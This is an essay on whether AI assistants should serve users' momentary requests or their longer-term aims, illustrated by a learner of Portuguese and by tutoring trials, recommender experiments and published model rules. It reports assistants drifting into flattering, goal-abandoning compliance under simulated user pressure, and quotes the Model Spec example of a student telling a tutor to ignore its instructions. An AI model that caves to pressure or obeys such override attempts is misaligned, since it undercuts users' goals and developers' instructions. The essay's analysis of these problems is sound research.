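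A small, costly signal makes steering easier. Suppose the assistant has a button that does nothing for Ana except show that she would rather have had coaching, and pressing it costs her 0.5 in effort. Suppose also that finished messages bring the system twice as much engagement as coaching. Ana can then accept about half of the finished messages it offers without making them the better choice for the system. Tonight she gets half of 9, minus 0.5, which is 4. From tomorrow she gets coaching worth 10. This beats accepting every message if

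4 + 10γ/(1 − γ) > 9/(1 − γ),

which holds when γ is above five-sixths. The button reduces the horizon she needs from 10 evenings to 6, because she no longer has to give up everything tonight to make her preference known.

Shirali's users discount the future at a steady rate, but Ana also has present bias. If her β is 0.5, which halves the value of every evening after tonight, she needs a horizon of more than 19 evenings without the button, or more than 11 with it. People with present bias are therefore the least likely to teach an assistant to look beyond their requests, even though they most need it to.

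The result is theoretical, and it assumes that users know how much each option benefits them. If Ana believed she was learning by reading her finished messages, she would see no reason to refuse them. An assistant that understands ordinary language makes signalling easy, since she can type "coach me instead". But if she types that on Monday and asks for a finished message on Tuesday, the assistant still has to decide which request to honour.

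### A weak will or a weak desire

An assistant could correct for Ana's present bias without waiting for her to steer it, but it would first have to know that she has one. She would make the same request if she had no present bias but cared only half as much about Portuguese. As with the professor's students, an observer can't tell from the outside whether her will or her desire is weak.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how general this problem is. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function, which represents what a person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, since a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever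 the person wants.

Watching Ana for longer would not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the system can already predict what the person would do in every situation, and it still cannot infer what they want.

Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. By that measure, some of the simplest explanations of Ana's behaviour are absurd. She might want nothing and be following a fixed routine. She might want to do exactly what she does at every moment and always succeed. Or she might want the opposite of what she does and always choose the worst option available. Each needs little more than a description of her behaviour. A realistic explanation is longer because it has to describe both her aims and the particular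 ways she falls short of them.

Reversing a realistic explanation also adds hardly any length. For almost any plausible account of Ana as someone who loves Portuguese but is bad at acting on it, there is an equally simple account in which she hates Portuguese and is bad at avoiding it. These results depend on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann rely on the idea of a "reasonable" language, which nobody has defined precisely. But it would be odd if the choice of programming language determined what Ana wants.

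An assistant therefore has to start with some assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and compare the problem to Hume's argument that facts alone cannot establish what ought to be.

The problem is less hopeless than it may seem, because people face it with one another and often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this agreement suggests people share many of these assumptions. If Ana sighs that she should have practised, her friends take it as a sign of weak will, without considering that she might hate Portuguese.

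Under similar assumptions, an assistant could test the two explanations of Ana's request by asking her on Monday whether she wants to practise on Tuesday. If only her will is weak, she'll say yes, because present bias doesn't stop her from planning to practise. If her desire is weak, she'll say no. But the test works only if she means what she says. If she says yes because she likes to think of herself as a linguist, the assistant will mistake a weak desire for a weak will.

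### Whether there is an inner chooser to find

All this assumes that Ana's errors hide a settled answer to what she wants. Economists who study irrational behaviour often assume the same. They treat departures from rational choice as mistakes and try to work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this preference purification. They argue that this approach amounts to modelling a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices, and that psychology gives little reason to believe such an agent exists.

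Applied to Ana, the objection is that her preferences may depend entirely on her circumstances. She prefers to practise when she is at lunch, just after a friend's joke, but prefers a finished message at ten in the evening. The present-bias formula only describes the difference between these preferences. An economist who treats the lunchtime preference as hers and the evening one as a distortion is adding a judgement about which is the mistake. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective part of the user has fixed values and makes accurate forecasts, which makes it look very like the inner rational agent.

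Not everyone who judges welfare by people's preferences relies on purification. *On the Econ within* (2016), the reply to Daniel Hausman's comments on the paper, acknowledges that he did not fully endorse the approach the paper criticised.

The best defence of purification drops the assumption that there is a rational agent inside the person. *The econ within or the econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. It argues that purification needs only the structural kind, which avoids the question of who inside Ana would have reasoned correctly. Ana wants to be fluent, believes that fluency requires practice, and does not intend to practise tonight or on any other night. Anyone can see that these attitudes don't fit together without supposing that a more rational Ana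 exists inside her.

This defence succeeds against the charge of bad psychology, but it doesn't tell an assistant what to do. Ana could make her attitudes fit together by practising or by giving up the idea of fluency, and coherence alone doesn't favour either. Ana may therefore have no hidden preference for an assistant to discover. The assistant could still help her form one by pointing out the conflict and asking how she wants to resolve it, though the way it asks might affect her answer.

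### Why ratings favour momentary wants

Developers of language models such as the one behind Ana's assistant rely heavily on ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate replies, and developers use these judgements to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a reply. The developers then adjust the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

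Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that this method ignores the long-term effects of using AI. People judge a reply when they receive it. By then they have enjoyed the main benefits of a finished message, which are saving effort, getting the job done and feeling capable. The costs, such as lost practice, come later.

Judging replies one at a time hides such drawbacks, however careful the judges are. If Ana rates each finished message 9 out of 10 and each correction of her own clumsy draft 6, the developers will conclude that finished messages serve her better.

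Replacing ratings with written principles doesn't automatically solve the problem. Denton and colleagues point out that developers who train models on explicit principles still mostly apply those principles to single replies. Companies that recommend videos and posts faced a similar problem years ago and began to optimise for longer-term value instead of clicks. But they usually measured that value by whether users came back, and people also come back to things they are addicted to.

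Denton and colleagues review other people's research and offer no new measurements. They accept that training is only one cause of the harms they describe, and that the remedy is difficult. Researchers would have to follow people for months or years, and even then they could hardly separate the effects of one kind of reply from those of everything else in people's lives. Denton and colleagues also do not want developers to replace immediate preferences with a single idea of what is good for everyone.

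### A test that sets goals against preferences

In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) built GoalPref-Bench to test whether a model sticks to a user's long-term goal under pressure. Each of its 250 scenarios, on subjects such as health and money, describes a person whose immediate preference conflicts with a goal. For example, someone who wants to get fit without injury may prefer extreme workouts to a gradual programme.

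Kelley and Riedl had one language model play both the assistant and the user for ten rounds. They instructed the simulated user to resist any advice that required effort, play down the difficulties and ask for shortcuts. After each round, another model judged whether the assistant was now going along with the preference at the expense of the goal.

Kelley and Riedl estimate that the odds of the assistant favouring the user's immediate preference rose by about 40 per cent with each round of conversation. The assistant favoured that preference even more often when the simulated user argued from personal experience. Simply giving the assistant a description of the user made no clear difference.

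If real assistants behave the same way, Ana could talk hers out of coaching her by complaining for long enough. But Kelley and Riedl gave the assistant in the test the user's real goal, which made its task easier than hers in one respect. The test therefore measures whether an assistant keeps to a goal it has been given, not whether it could have discovered that goal.

The test may also exaggerate the problem. The instructions called for a balanced reply that considered both the goal and the user's immediate concerns, and listed reasons for pleasing the user. No human users took part. A real person who objected ten times might have changed their mind about the goal, and an assistant that ignored the objections would be stubborn.

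Kelley and Riedl's other experiments suggest that knowing more about a user can make an assistant more willing to challenge them. They gave nine models 250 requests for personal advice, with and without a description of the person asking. The replies written with a description were more emotionally supportive in 66 per cent of comparisons, but more accepting of how the person had framed the problem in only 27 per cent. But in debates, a description usually made the models more open to the user's opinion, especially if the user seemed to want validation. An assistant that knew Ana well might question her request when she asked for advice, yet give way if she argued with it.

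### What people think of flattering replies later

Some evidence suggests that people like AI to agree with them. Kelley and Riedl cite 2025 research by Eder and colleagues in which users reported more trust in models that shared their opinions. They also cite Cheng and colleagues, who found that flattering replies left people more convinced that they had behaved well and less willing to repair a quarrel. People convinced in this way have little reason to give the reply a low rating, because they think it was true.

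Advice can also be popular without doing much good. The work that Denton and colleagues review includes a 2026 paper in which Luettgau and colleagues report that people readily follow personal advice from AI but that the advice doesn't improve their wellbeing.

To find out whether people change their minds about AI replies, researchers have to ask them again. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, did this with a browser extension that eight people used for two weeks. The extension prompted them to rate a conversation with an AI when it ended, and again when they opened an email that seemed related, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. The participants rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart.

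| Rating | Times it changed | Rose | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 |
| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 |

Most changes were for the worse, though only the fall in trust was statistically significant, and only barely. In interviews, participants described how they came to think less of a reply. One had relied on ChatGPT to tell colleagues confidently about a workplace policy, then learned that the employer had repealed it. Another followed a recipe that turned out to be confusing. Being asked the same questions repeatedly also made this participant notice how often the AI was too affirming and decide to take its praise less seriously.

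This is some evidence that first ratings are too high, and one person's account suggests that flattery is part of the reason. But it doesn't show that people regret help that leaves them less capable, because the participants mostly discovered that a reply was wrong or less useful than it had seemed. Ana's finished messages are correct and useful, and two days later, when her friend has replied warmly, she might well raise her rating. She would have reason to regret the messages only when she tried to write one herself and couldn't, which might happen a year later or never.

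### Asking, asking again and learning values

The simplest remedy is to ask people what they want. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a platform can estimate how moreish its content is by asking users how long they would like to stay. If people want to view five items but view nine, the four extra items imply a p of 0.8. Surveys can also show how satisfaction changes with the length of a visit. If it rises and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too moreish, and the platform could help people stop sooner.

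Ana's assistant could similarly ask how many messages she would like to write herself each week, and compare her answer with how many she actually writes. A number is much more useful than a general statement that she wants to be fluent, because it shows roughly how much ease she is willing to give up. But if she doesn't think about the tiresome evenings when she picks the number, falling short of it may only show that she was too optimistic.

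Eliminating regret would be the wrong aim. Kleinberg and colleagues note that people who never use a platform never regret time spent on it. Ana could avoid falling short by setting herself a target of zero messages.

Asking again later can show whether an answer lasts, but people's answers also vary for no good reason. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise*, analysed answers from 404 people over three to five sessions each. In each session, participants made a series of choices about which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Six of the pairs were repeated. On average, people changed their answer to the same question between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the choice was difficult.

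Some participants seemed to settle on a simpler rule as they went on. Others changed their answers in ways that could reflect tiredness or wandering attention. Keswani and colleagues want AI to follow real changes of mind and ignore arbitrary ones, but choices alone aren't enough to tell the two apart. They also doubt that the later answer should always take priority.

Asking Ana thirty times would average out random variation, but if the assistant always asked late in the evening, it would learn only what she wants at that hour. It would do better to ask at different times, and to ask some questions after she has tried a week of coaching, so that she knows what she is choosing between. It would still have to decide how to weigh her answers if they differed.

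A more ambitious approach is to learn people's values instead of their preferences. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that a preference ranking can show that Ana ranks one thing above another, but not whether she does so because of an impulse, social pressure, an addiction or a deeply held value. They propose "thick models of value", which would represent what people care about and how their reasons fit together. For example, an assistant might learn that a person who asks about health cares about vitality and joy, not about living as long as possible.

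Knowing Ana's reasons would help her assistant with requests it had never seen. If she wants to learn Portuguese so that she can joke with her friends, it should coach her on messages to them and write the letter to her landlord for her. If she wanted it for a job in Lisbon, the letter might be the better exercise. The assistant could not learn her reasons from thirty requests for finished messages, but it might learn them from one conversation about why she is studying.

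Edelman and colleagues admit that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. The models also have to distinguish values from mere tastes or compulsions. Edelman and colleagues criticise economists for correcting preferences with standards from outside the preferences themselves, but their own distinction also needs an outside normative standard. Their approach has the advantage of making that standard explicit, so people can argue about it.

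Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that assistants should not aim to satisfy preferences at all. They want each AI system to meet standards that suit its role and that the people it affects could agree on. A good language teacher listens to pupils but does not write their homework whenever they ask. An assistant in that role would not need to work out what Ana truly prefers every evening before deciding whether to coach her.

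But a defender of preference-satisfying AI can't simply adopt this solution. If the assistant coaches Ana because good teachers do, it is following a standard of good teaching, and her growth no longer depends on the assistant satisfying her preferences. The defender could reply that the standard applies only because Ana asked for a teacher. But the assistant would still have to decide what to do when she asks it, late one evening, to stop teaching her.

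## Trials of systems built to serve people's longer-term aims

Researchers and companies have built systems that aim at what people would like to want or what they need to learn, and compared them with systems that give people what they ask for. These trials test two premises of the reply: that a system can detect and serve a wish to improve, and that people who get such help become more capable. An early trial involved news articles, and most later trials involve AI tutors.

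### Recommending what people would ideally read

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built one algorithm to predict which articles people actually wanted to read and another to predict which they ideally wanted to read. They first asked 898 people to rate news articles on both questions, then trained models to predict each person's ratings from how that person had responded to 42 other articles, including which ones they were inclined to read now and which to save for later. The algorithm for ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, and the one for actual preferences a story about a paternity scandal.

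In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants each received one article, chosen by one of the two algorithms or at random. The most informative comparison covers 2,504 people for whom the two algorithms would have picked different articles. The figures below are averages on a seven-point scale, except in the first row.

| Response | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
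| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People would also pay 19 per cent more per month for the service that followed their ideals. If the two groups were about equal in size, the gain in feeling better off was roughly 0.37 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average), and the loss of enjoyment was 0.26 SD. The effects on payment and on using the service again were only about 0.1 SD. A company that switched to ideal preferences would therefore lose nearly a quarter of its clicks for a modest gain in goodwill, and Khambatta and colleagues expect companies that profit from engagement to resist.

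Participants had to read the recommended article whether or not they had chosen it. This makes the comparison fair, but it also makes the ideal recommendations look more effective than they would be in practice, where an article does nothing for people who skip it. Participants also rated the articles straight after reading, so their ratings have the same weakness as the ones developers use to train assistants. Nobody checked whether the people who read about personal finance went on to save more money, and some may have felt better off just because they had read something respectable.

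Still, the trial supports the premise that a system can detect aspirations. The algorithm inferred new users' ideals from their behaviour alone. It could do so only because the researchers had asked the first 898 people about their ideals. Those answers supplied the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed every such system needs. The trial also suggests that ideals and wants often agree. If the three groups were of equal size, both algorithms would have picked the same article for about four people in ten.

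In a more recent experiment, Schleef (2026) let people choose their algorithm. The study first measured participants' preferences, then had them make choices with the help of either an algorithm that served only their interests or a biased one. They chose better options with the unbiased algorithm, and most were willing to pay something for better recommendations, though the amounts varied widely. But the unbiased algorithm served the preferences people had, and the study did not separately measure the preferences they wished they had.

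### Chatbots that give answers and chatbots that give hints

Trials of AI tutors have two advantages as evidence. Learning takes effort over weeks, rather than the few minutes needed to read a worthy article, and researchers can test what students can do once the AI is gone.

Bastani and colleagues ran the best-known of these trials, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Some pupils practised mathematics with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4. Others used a version that had teachers' notes on common mistakes and instructions to give hints instead of answers. The rest had only their books and notes. The plain chatbot raised marks on the practice problems by 48 per cent, and the hint-giving version raised them by 127 per cent. The pupils then sat an exam without AI. Those who had used the plain chatbot scored 17 per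 cent lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had received hints scored about the same as that group.

The plain chatbot treated these pupils much as Ana's assistant treats her, and it had the effect that critics of such assistants would predict. The hint-giving version prevented the harm, but it is still awkward for defenders of the reply, because the pupils who used it learned no more than pupils with a textbook, despite doing far better during practice.

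*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports a similar gap between assisted and unassisted work among students learning to write mathematical proofs. The researchers gave 75 students access to an AI support system earlier than 78 others. The students with early access scored 2.56 points higher on homework. On a midterm taken without AI, they scored 2.47 points lower after adjustment for an earlier midterm, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

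Other trials have found learning gains. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), one study session raised test scores by about 1 SD, and access to AI added roughly another 0.25 SD. The average gain across 14 other studies was 0.19 SD. Some of the gain from AI in the 2026 trial may not be learning, because students with AI were also more likely to break the rules in the first test. They didn't rate their own knowledge higher than the other students did, so an assistant that relied on their judgement would not have detected whatever they had learned.

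AI tutors do seem able to teach. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. The AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains, although the researchers had given the AI models little more than two prompts. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) found a gain of 0.33 SD among British pupils revising for school science exams. That result is less secure because 31 per cent of the pupils dropped out before the final test, and more of those who dropped out were in the group without the tutor.

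Students can learn less when a tutor holds back its help until they have tried for themselves. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports an experiment with 334 university students preparing for an economics exam that paid them for doing well. One group had only a textbook, another had to read on their own before they could use an AI tutor, and a third could use the tutor whenever they liked. The students with unrestricted access learned more than those who had to wait. The benefit was concentrated among students who were good at managing their own studying, apparently because they knew when to ask for help and the forced wait took that decision away from them. Unlike Ana, the students also had money at stake in an exam they would sit without AI.

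### A lesson built around the tutor in Sierra Leone

All these students studied in sessions organised for them. In schools, the results have depended heavily on whether students use the tutor at all.

The most encouraging school trial took place in Sierra Leone between October and December 2025. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools. Some classes carried on as usual, while others spent half their lessons using Guided Learning, a mode of Google's assistant Gemini that leads students through a problem with questions. The teachers set the aims of each lesson and wrote the opening prompts. Students worked with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned.

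After eight weeks of such lessons, students in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than students in the other classes, enough to move an average student past about a tenth of their classmates. Because the trial randomised only 48 classes, the true effect could plausibly be close to zero or almost twice this estimate. Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini.

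Google and Fab AI had asked students to use the tutor for 12 hours but expected much less, because people often ignore new educational tools. However, 69 per cent of students reached 12 hours, and some classes did more than twice that. Teachers reported that students hurried to class and asked for more time with Gemini. Some of that enthusiasm may have been for the devices, and it might have faded after a ninth or tenth week.

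Students who were already good at mathematics gained the most. A student who started one standard deviation (SD) above average gained an estimated 0.45 SD or so, while one who started 1 SD below gained only about 0.06 SD. Google and Fab AI suspect that weaker students lacked motivation or had trouble reading and using a computer. A preference-satisfying AI that worked like this would help people improve, but mainly those who were already ahead.

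The trial cannot show how much of the gain came from Gemini, because the new lessons also differed from the old ones in several other ways, including the pair work and the planned discussion. Google and Fab AI say the teachers' contribution was as essential as Gemini's.

### A tutor one click away in Tennessee

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report a longer trial in which students chose whether to talk to an AI tutor. Over two school years, the researchers randomly assigned year groups in 18 Tennessee middle schools either to practise mathematics on Khan Academy, a website with exercises and videos, or to continue with their usual remedial lessons. The website came with the tutor, Khanmigo, which asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. The students were behind in mathematics and practised in small groups during compulsory daily sessions.

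The programme raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. The estimated gain was 0.14 SD for students who participated actively throughout the second year. Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, prefers the higher figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, and it is a fair estimate of what full participation achieves. But both figures include the effect of the ordinary exercises, and Oreopoulos and Low point out that students gain about as much per hour from Khan Academy without an AI tutor.

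Nearly all the students tried the tutor Khanmigo, but half sent it no messages on at least two-thirds of the days they practised. The typical student consulted it in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5 per cent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. According to Chalkbeat, an education news site, some students tried to persuade the tutor to give them the answer.

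In January 2026, Khan Academy made its AI tutor open automatically shortly after each exercise loaded, but the share of sessions in which students wrote to it did not detectably change. Oreopoulos and Low suggest that present bias, habit and reluctance to ask for help kept students from using it. In a smaller experiment in the same district, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, found the most promising results when the tutor was part of a routine that required students to master one exercise before starting the next, but even those gains were only marginally significant.

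Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for "a keen, engaged student", but that most students don't use it that way. LA School Report describes the same problem at other schools, where students in an AI tutoring programme averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, instead of the expected two half-hour sessions.

### The tutor that seemed to lower grades

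Access to an AI tutor appeared to harm students at the University of Maryland. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 instructors, with 2,379 students in their courses, would add the university's AI study assistant in autumn 2025. Where instructors taught sections of the same course, students with access to the assistant got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students without it. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations and less certain. Students with access also took part much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments. The drop in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university as for other students.

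Liu and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have replaced other ways of learning. Nearly three-quarters of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1 per cent were for feedback on their own work.

This explanation is hard to accept because few students used the assistant. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, reports that only about 15 per cent of the students with access opened it, and about 40 per cent of those did so only once. If users bore the whole loss, and made up the same share of the sections that gave the 0.37 figure, they lost about 2.5 SD on average. A loss that large would take an average student to the bottom 1 per cent of the class, which is hard to believe of a chatbot that many users opened only once.

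Access could have lowered grades in another way, for example if instructors gave less help because they expected the assistant to provide it. With only 15 instructors in each group, those with the assistant might also have been stricter markers by chance. The university's provost told Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, that the trial had produced no clear findings, and the university has put off offering the assistant to everyone. The trial is better evidence of how students use an optional AI assistant than of how it affects their grades.

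### The design, the teacher or the wish to learn

The table sets out who decided how students would use the AI in each of the main trials.

| Trial | What the AI did | Who decided on its use | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Gave answers | Pupils, in set practice sessions | Exam scores 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues | Gave hints | Pupils, in set practice sessions | No clear difference |
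| Google and Fab AI | Asked guiding questions | Teachers, for half of lessons | 0.26 SD higher |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Asked guiding questions | Students, in compulsory sessions | 0.06–0.08 SD higher, much as with exercises alone |
| Liu and colleagues | Mostly gave direct answers | Students, whenever they liked | Grades 0.29–0.37 SD lower, cause unclear |

Design matters, since Bastani and colleagues got different exam results from the same model with different instructions. But good design isn't enough to get students to use a system. Khanmigo and Guided Learning both ask guiding questions, yet students in Tennessee mostly ignored Khanmigo, while students in Sierra Leone spent hours with Guided Learning.

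The teacher's role explains more of that difference. In Sierra Leone, the lesson consisted of working with Gemini, so a student who ignored it would also have been ignoring the teacher and a partner. In Tennessee, students could finish the exercises without speaking to the tutor. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a case between the two. Teachers in Arizona assigned problems to students on a website with an AI tutor called Goblins, and half of the 6,000 students did at least two problems a week, whereas only about 5 per cent of students typically use educational software as intended. The students who did more problems scored 0.11 SD higher in mathematics, but they may have been keener to begin with.

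*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports the largest trial, which involved 7,200 students whose instructors built the AI tools they thought would help their own classes. Students learned more, but were no more active in their courses and no more satisfied with them. Developers judging the tools only by engagement or ratings would have seen no reason to keep them.

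Students' wish to learn is harder to assess, because none of these trials compared students who wanted to learn with students who didn't. The gains that Fischer and colleagues found among well-organised students suggest that motivation or self-control matters. The larger gains of strong students in Sierra Leone might suggest the same, although students can be good at mathematics without wanting to get better at it. At Maryland, students who had done well at high school generally used the assistant less than those who had done badly, so students who seek help from an AI aren't always the keenest.

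The teacher's importance is a problem for the reply. The trials support the claim that AI can help people grow, but in the most successful school trials the system served what a teacher wanted for the students. When students could choose from moment to moment whether to be taught, they mostly chose not to be. Ana is an adult with no teacher, and her position is closest to that of the student in Tennessee who could reach a tutor with one click but had no particular need to.

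A trial with adults who had picked their own subject, as Ana picked Portuguese, might well turn out better than one in remedial mathematics, which nobody chose. It would have to follow them for months, because Ana was keen at first too.

### Learning modes and how to leave them

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini offer learning modes that adults can use on their own. Anthropic introduced one for universities in April 2025 and later opened it to other Claude users. OpenAI added study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025, and Google launched Guided Learning the following month. The modes work in much the same way, with the assistant asking what the user already knows, breaking the problem into steps and giving hints before an answer.

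Users could easily leave these learning modes from the start. ChatGPT users could switch study mode off in the middle of a conversation, Claude users could pick a different style from a menu, and Gemini users could open an ordinary chat. In the earlier example, Ana would practise only if the easy option took more than 2 units of effort, and a click takes far less. She might turn on a learning mode at lunch and turn it off at ten in the evening. A mode that was harder to leave would be a commitment device.

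OpenAI no longer relies on its younger users to choose a learning mode. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* explains that, since August 2026, the company has automatically placed people in a version meant to help them learn and think critically if they say they are 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* announced flashcards and quizzes for this version in October. The default reaches people who would never have looked for a learning mode, but it rests on a judgement about what is good for teenagers, and few people would accept the same treatment for a woman who wants to send a message to her friends.

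The Maryland trial offers one measure of how often people choose such modes when they have to switch them on. The university's assistant gave direct answers unless the instructor selected a tutor mode that guided students towards them. Only two instructors had that mode on at the end of the term, according to a passage Bartanen quotes from the paper. The instructors taught for a living and received weekly emails about the tool, so there is little reason to expect Ana to be more likely to switch on such a mode late in the evening.

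### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies also publish rules for how their models should behave when no learning mode is on. Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the character and conduct that the company trains for. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude not to encourage people to use it or depend on it more than is in their genuine interest. Anthropic considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve their own abilities. Anthropic also asks Claude to care about people's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic.

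This is close to the standard of reflective preference that defenders of the reply need. It also gives some weight to a person's stated aspiration, even when their requests conflict with it.

OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, tells models to consider the goals behind a request as well as its wording, and not to flatter users. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section meant to discourage isolation and emotional reliance on the assistant. That section is more relevant to lonely people than to people who are losing a skill.

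The Model Spec's ranking of instructions matters more for learning. Instructions from a developer, a business that builds a product on OpenAI's model, generally outrank a user's. The first version, in 2024, illustrated this with a mathematics tutor. The developer has told the model to give hints and no full solutions, and a student tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem. The model should keep giving hints. But when two instructions from the same user conflict, the later one normally replaces the earlier one.

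### Ana under these rules

If Ana's assistant were Claude and still had access to her early remark that she wanted to become fluent, the constitution's exception for people who want to improve would apply to her. Claude should then do more than write her thirtieth message without comment, and could offer to correct a draft or ask whether she still wants to learn.

The rule gives much less guidance if she says no. Given Anthropic's warning against paternalism, Claude should probably then write the message, and perhaps raise the matter again another day. If she says no on all thirty evenings, the rule will have added reminders but changed little else.

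Under the Model Spec, the outcome depends on who set up the lesson. If Ana used a language school's app that instructed the model to give only hints, the model should keep to hints even when she pleaded for a finished message. If she had typed "coach me" herself on Monday and asked for a finished message on Tuesday, the model would normally follow Tuesday's request. It could consider her underlying goal of becoming fluent, but a goal is easier to override than an instruction. The school's wish that she learn would therefore be harder to override than her own. There are good reasons for this, since people must be able to change their minds and a business needs its product to work as designed, but it gives an adult learning alone the least protection from her own momentary wants.

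There is little evidence on whether models follow such rules in ordinary use. In Sierra Leone, with a learning mode on, 76 per cent of Gemini's messages contained guiding questions and only 2 per cent gave direct solutions. This was an easy test, because the students mainly wanted direct answers in only 5 per cent of conversations and had a teacher in the room. Someone who simply wants to finish a task would press the model much harder for direct answers.

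Kelley and Riedl's simulated users applied that kind of pressure, and the models increasingly gave in within a single conversation. A system serving Ana's aim would have to keep to it through months of ordinary requests, most of which never mention it.

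## Letting people bind themselves through an assistant

Ana could settle the conflict between her wants in advance by telling her assistant one morning not to write or translate Portuguese messages for her after seven in the evening, even if she asks. If she is tired that night and asks anyway, the assistant offers to correct her own draft instead. Her rule is a commitment device and, unlike a learning mode, it still holds when she gets tired of practising.

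The idea appeals to defenders of the reply because the assistant needs no theory of what is good for Ana. It also doesn't have to guess from thirty requests that she really wants something else, because she has told it so. When it refuses her, it is still acting on one of her preferences. But under OpenAI's published rules, her evening request would normally replace her morning one. A company that let users bind themselves would have to give their binding instructions a special status, so that a later request could not simply cancel them.

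### What the rule has to settle

Ana may never make a rule if she has to think of it herself. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, ran an experiment with about 2,000 American adults, some of whom could set daily time limits for the apps on their phones. Only 23 per cent of participants were moderately or very interested in limits at first. But after the researchers asked people in a survey what limits they would like and encouraged them to set them, 89 per cent of those who could set limits did so. Most phones come with similar tools that few people use, partly because phone makers put them deep in settings menus. An assistant could likewise ask Ana, after her tenth finished message, whether she would like a rule. If the company switched the rule on without asking, it would be acting on its own view of what is good for her.

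The next choice is how strict to make the rule. Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023) explain in *SwitchTube* that people easily get round weak limits but abandon tools that are too strict, which also tend to block things they still need. To avoid this, Lukoff and colleagues built a YouTube app with one mode that opens on a search box and another that opens on recommendations. In their study, 46 people used each mode for a week and a version that let them switch between the two for another week. Participants felt more satisfied and more in control with the switchable version. Free switching would suit Ana less well, because late in the evening she would switch to finished messages. Lukoff and colleagues also describe users of another tool, HabitLab, who tended to start with difficult obstacles and drift towards easier ones, always hoping to go back.

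A narrow rule would get in Ana's way less. The assistant could refuse to write to her friends but still correct her drafts and handle letters to her landlord. A weekly allowance of four finished messages might backfire if Ana treated it as permission to use all four. Techno Sapiens' *Are screen time limits backfiring?* describes experiments in which people who set themselves time limits spent more time than people without limits, unless the limits were very low.

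She can open a rival assistant however strict the rule is, so the rule can only make the easy option harder. That may be enough, because on the figures used earlier, she practises once the easy option takes her more than 2 units of effort.

A delay is one way to make a limit harder to override. In the phone experiment, some people who reached a limit could get more time at once, some had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes for it, and others could not extend their limits at all. In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) explain that if temptation fades quickly, even a short wait lets people decide more as they would wish. They have not yet published the results for the different delays. A few minutes may be enough to weaken an urge to scroll, but Ana's tiredness will be worse by eleven. She would do better with a rule that she can cancel at any time, with the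 cancellation taking effect the next morning.

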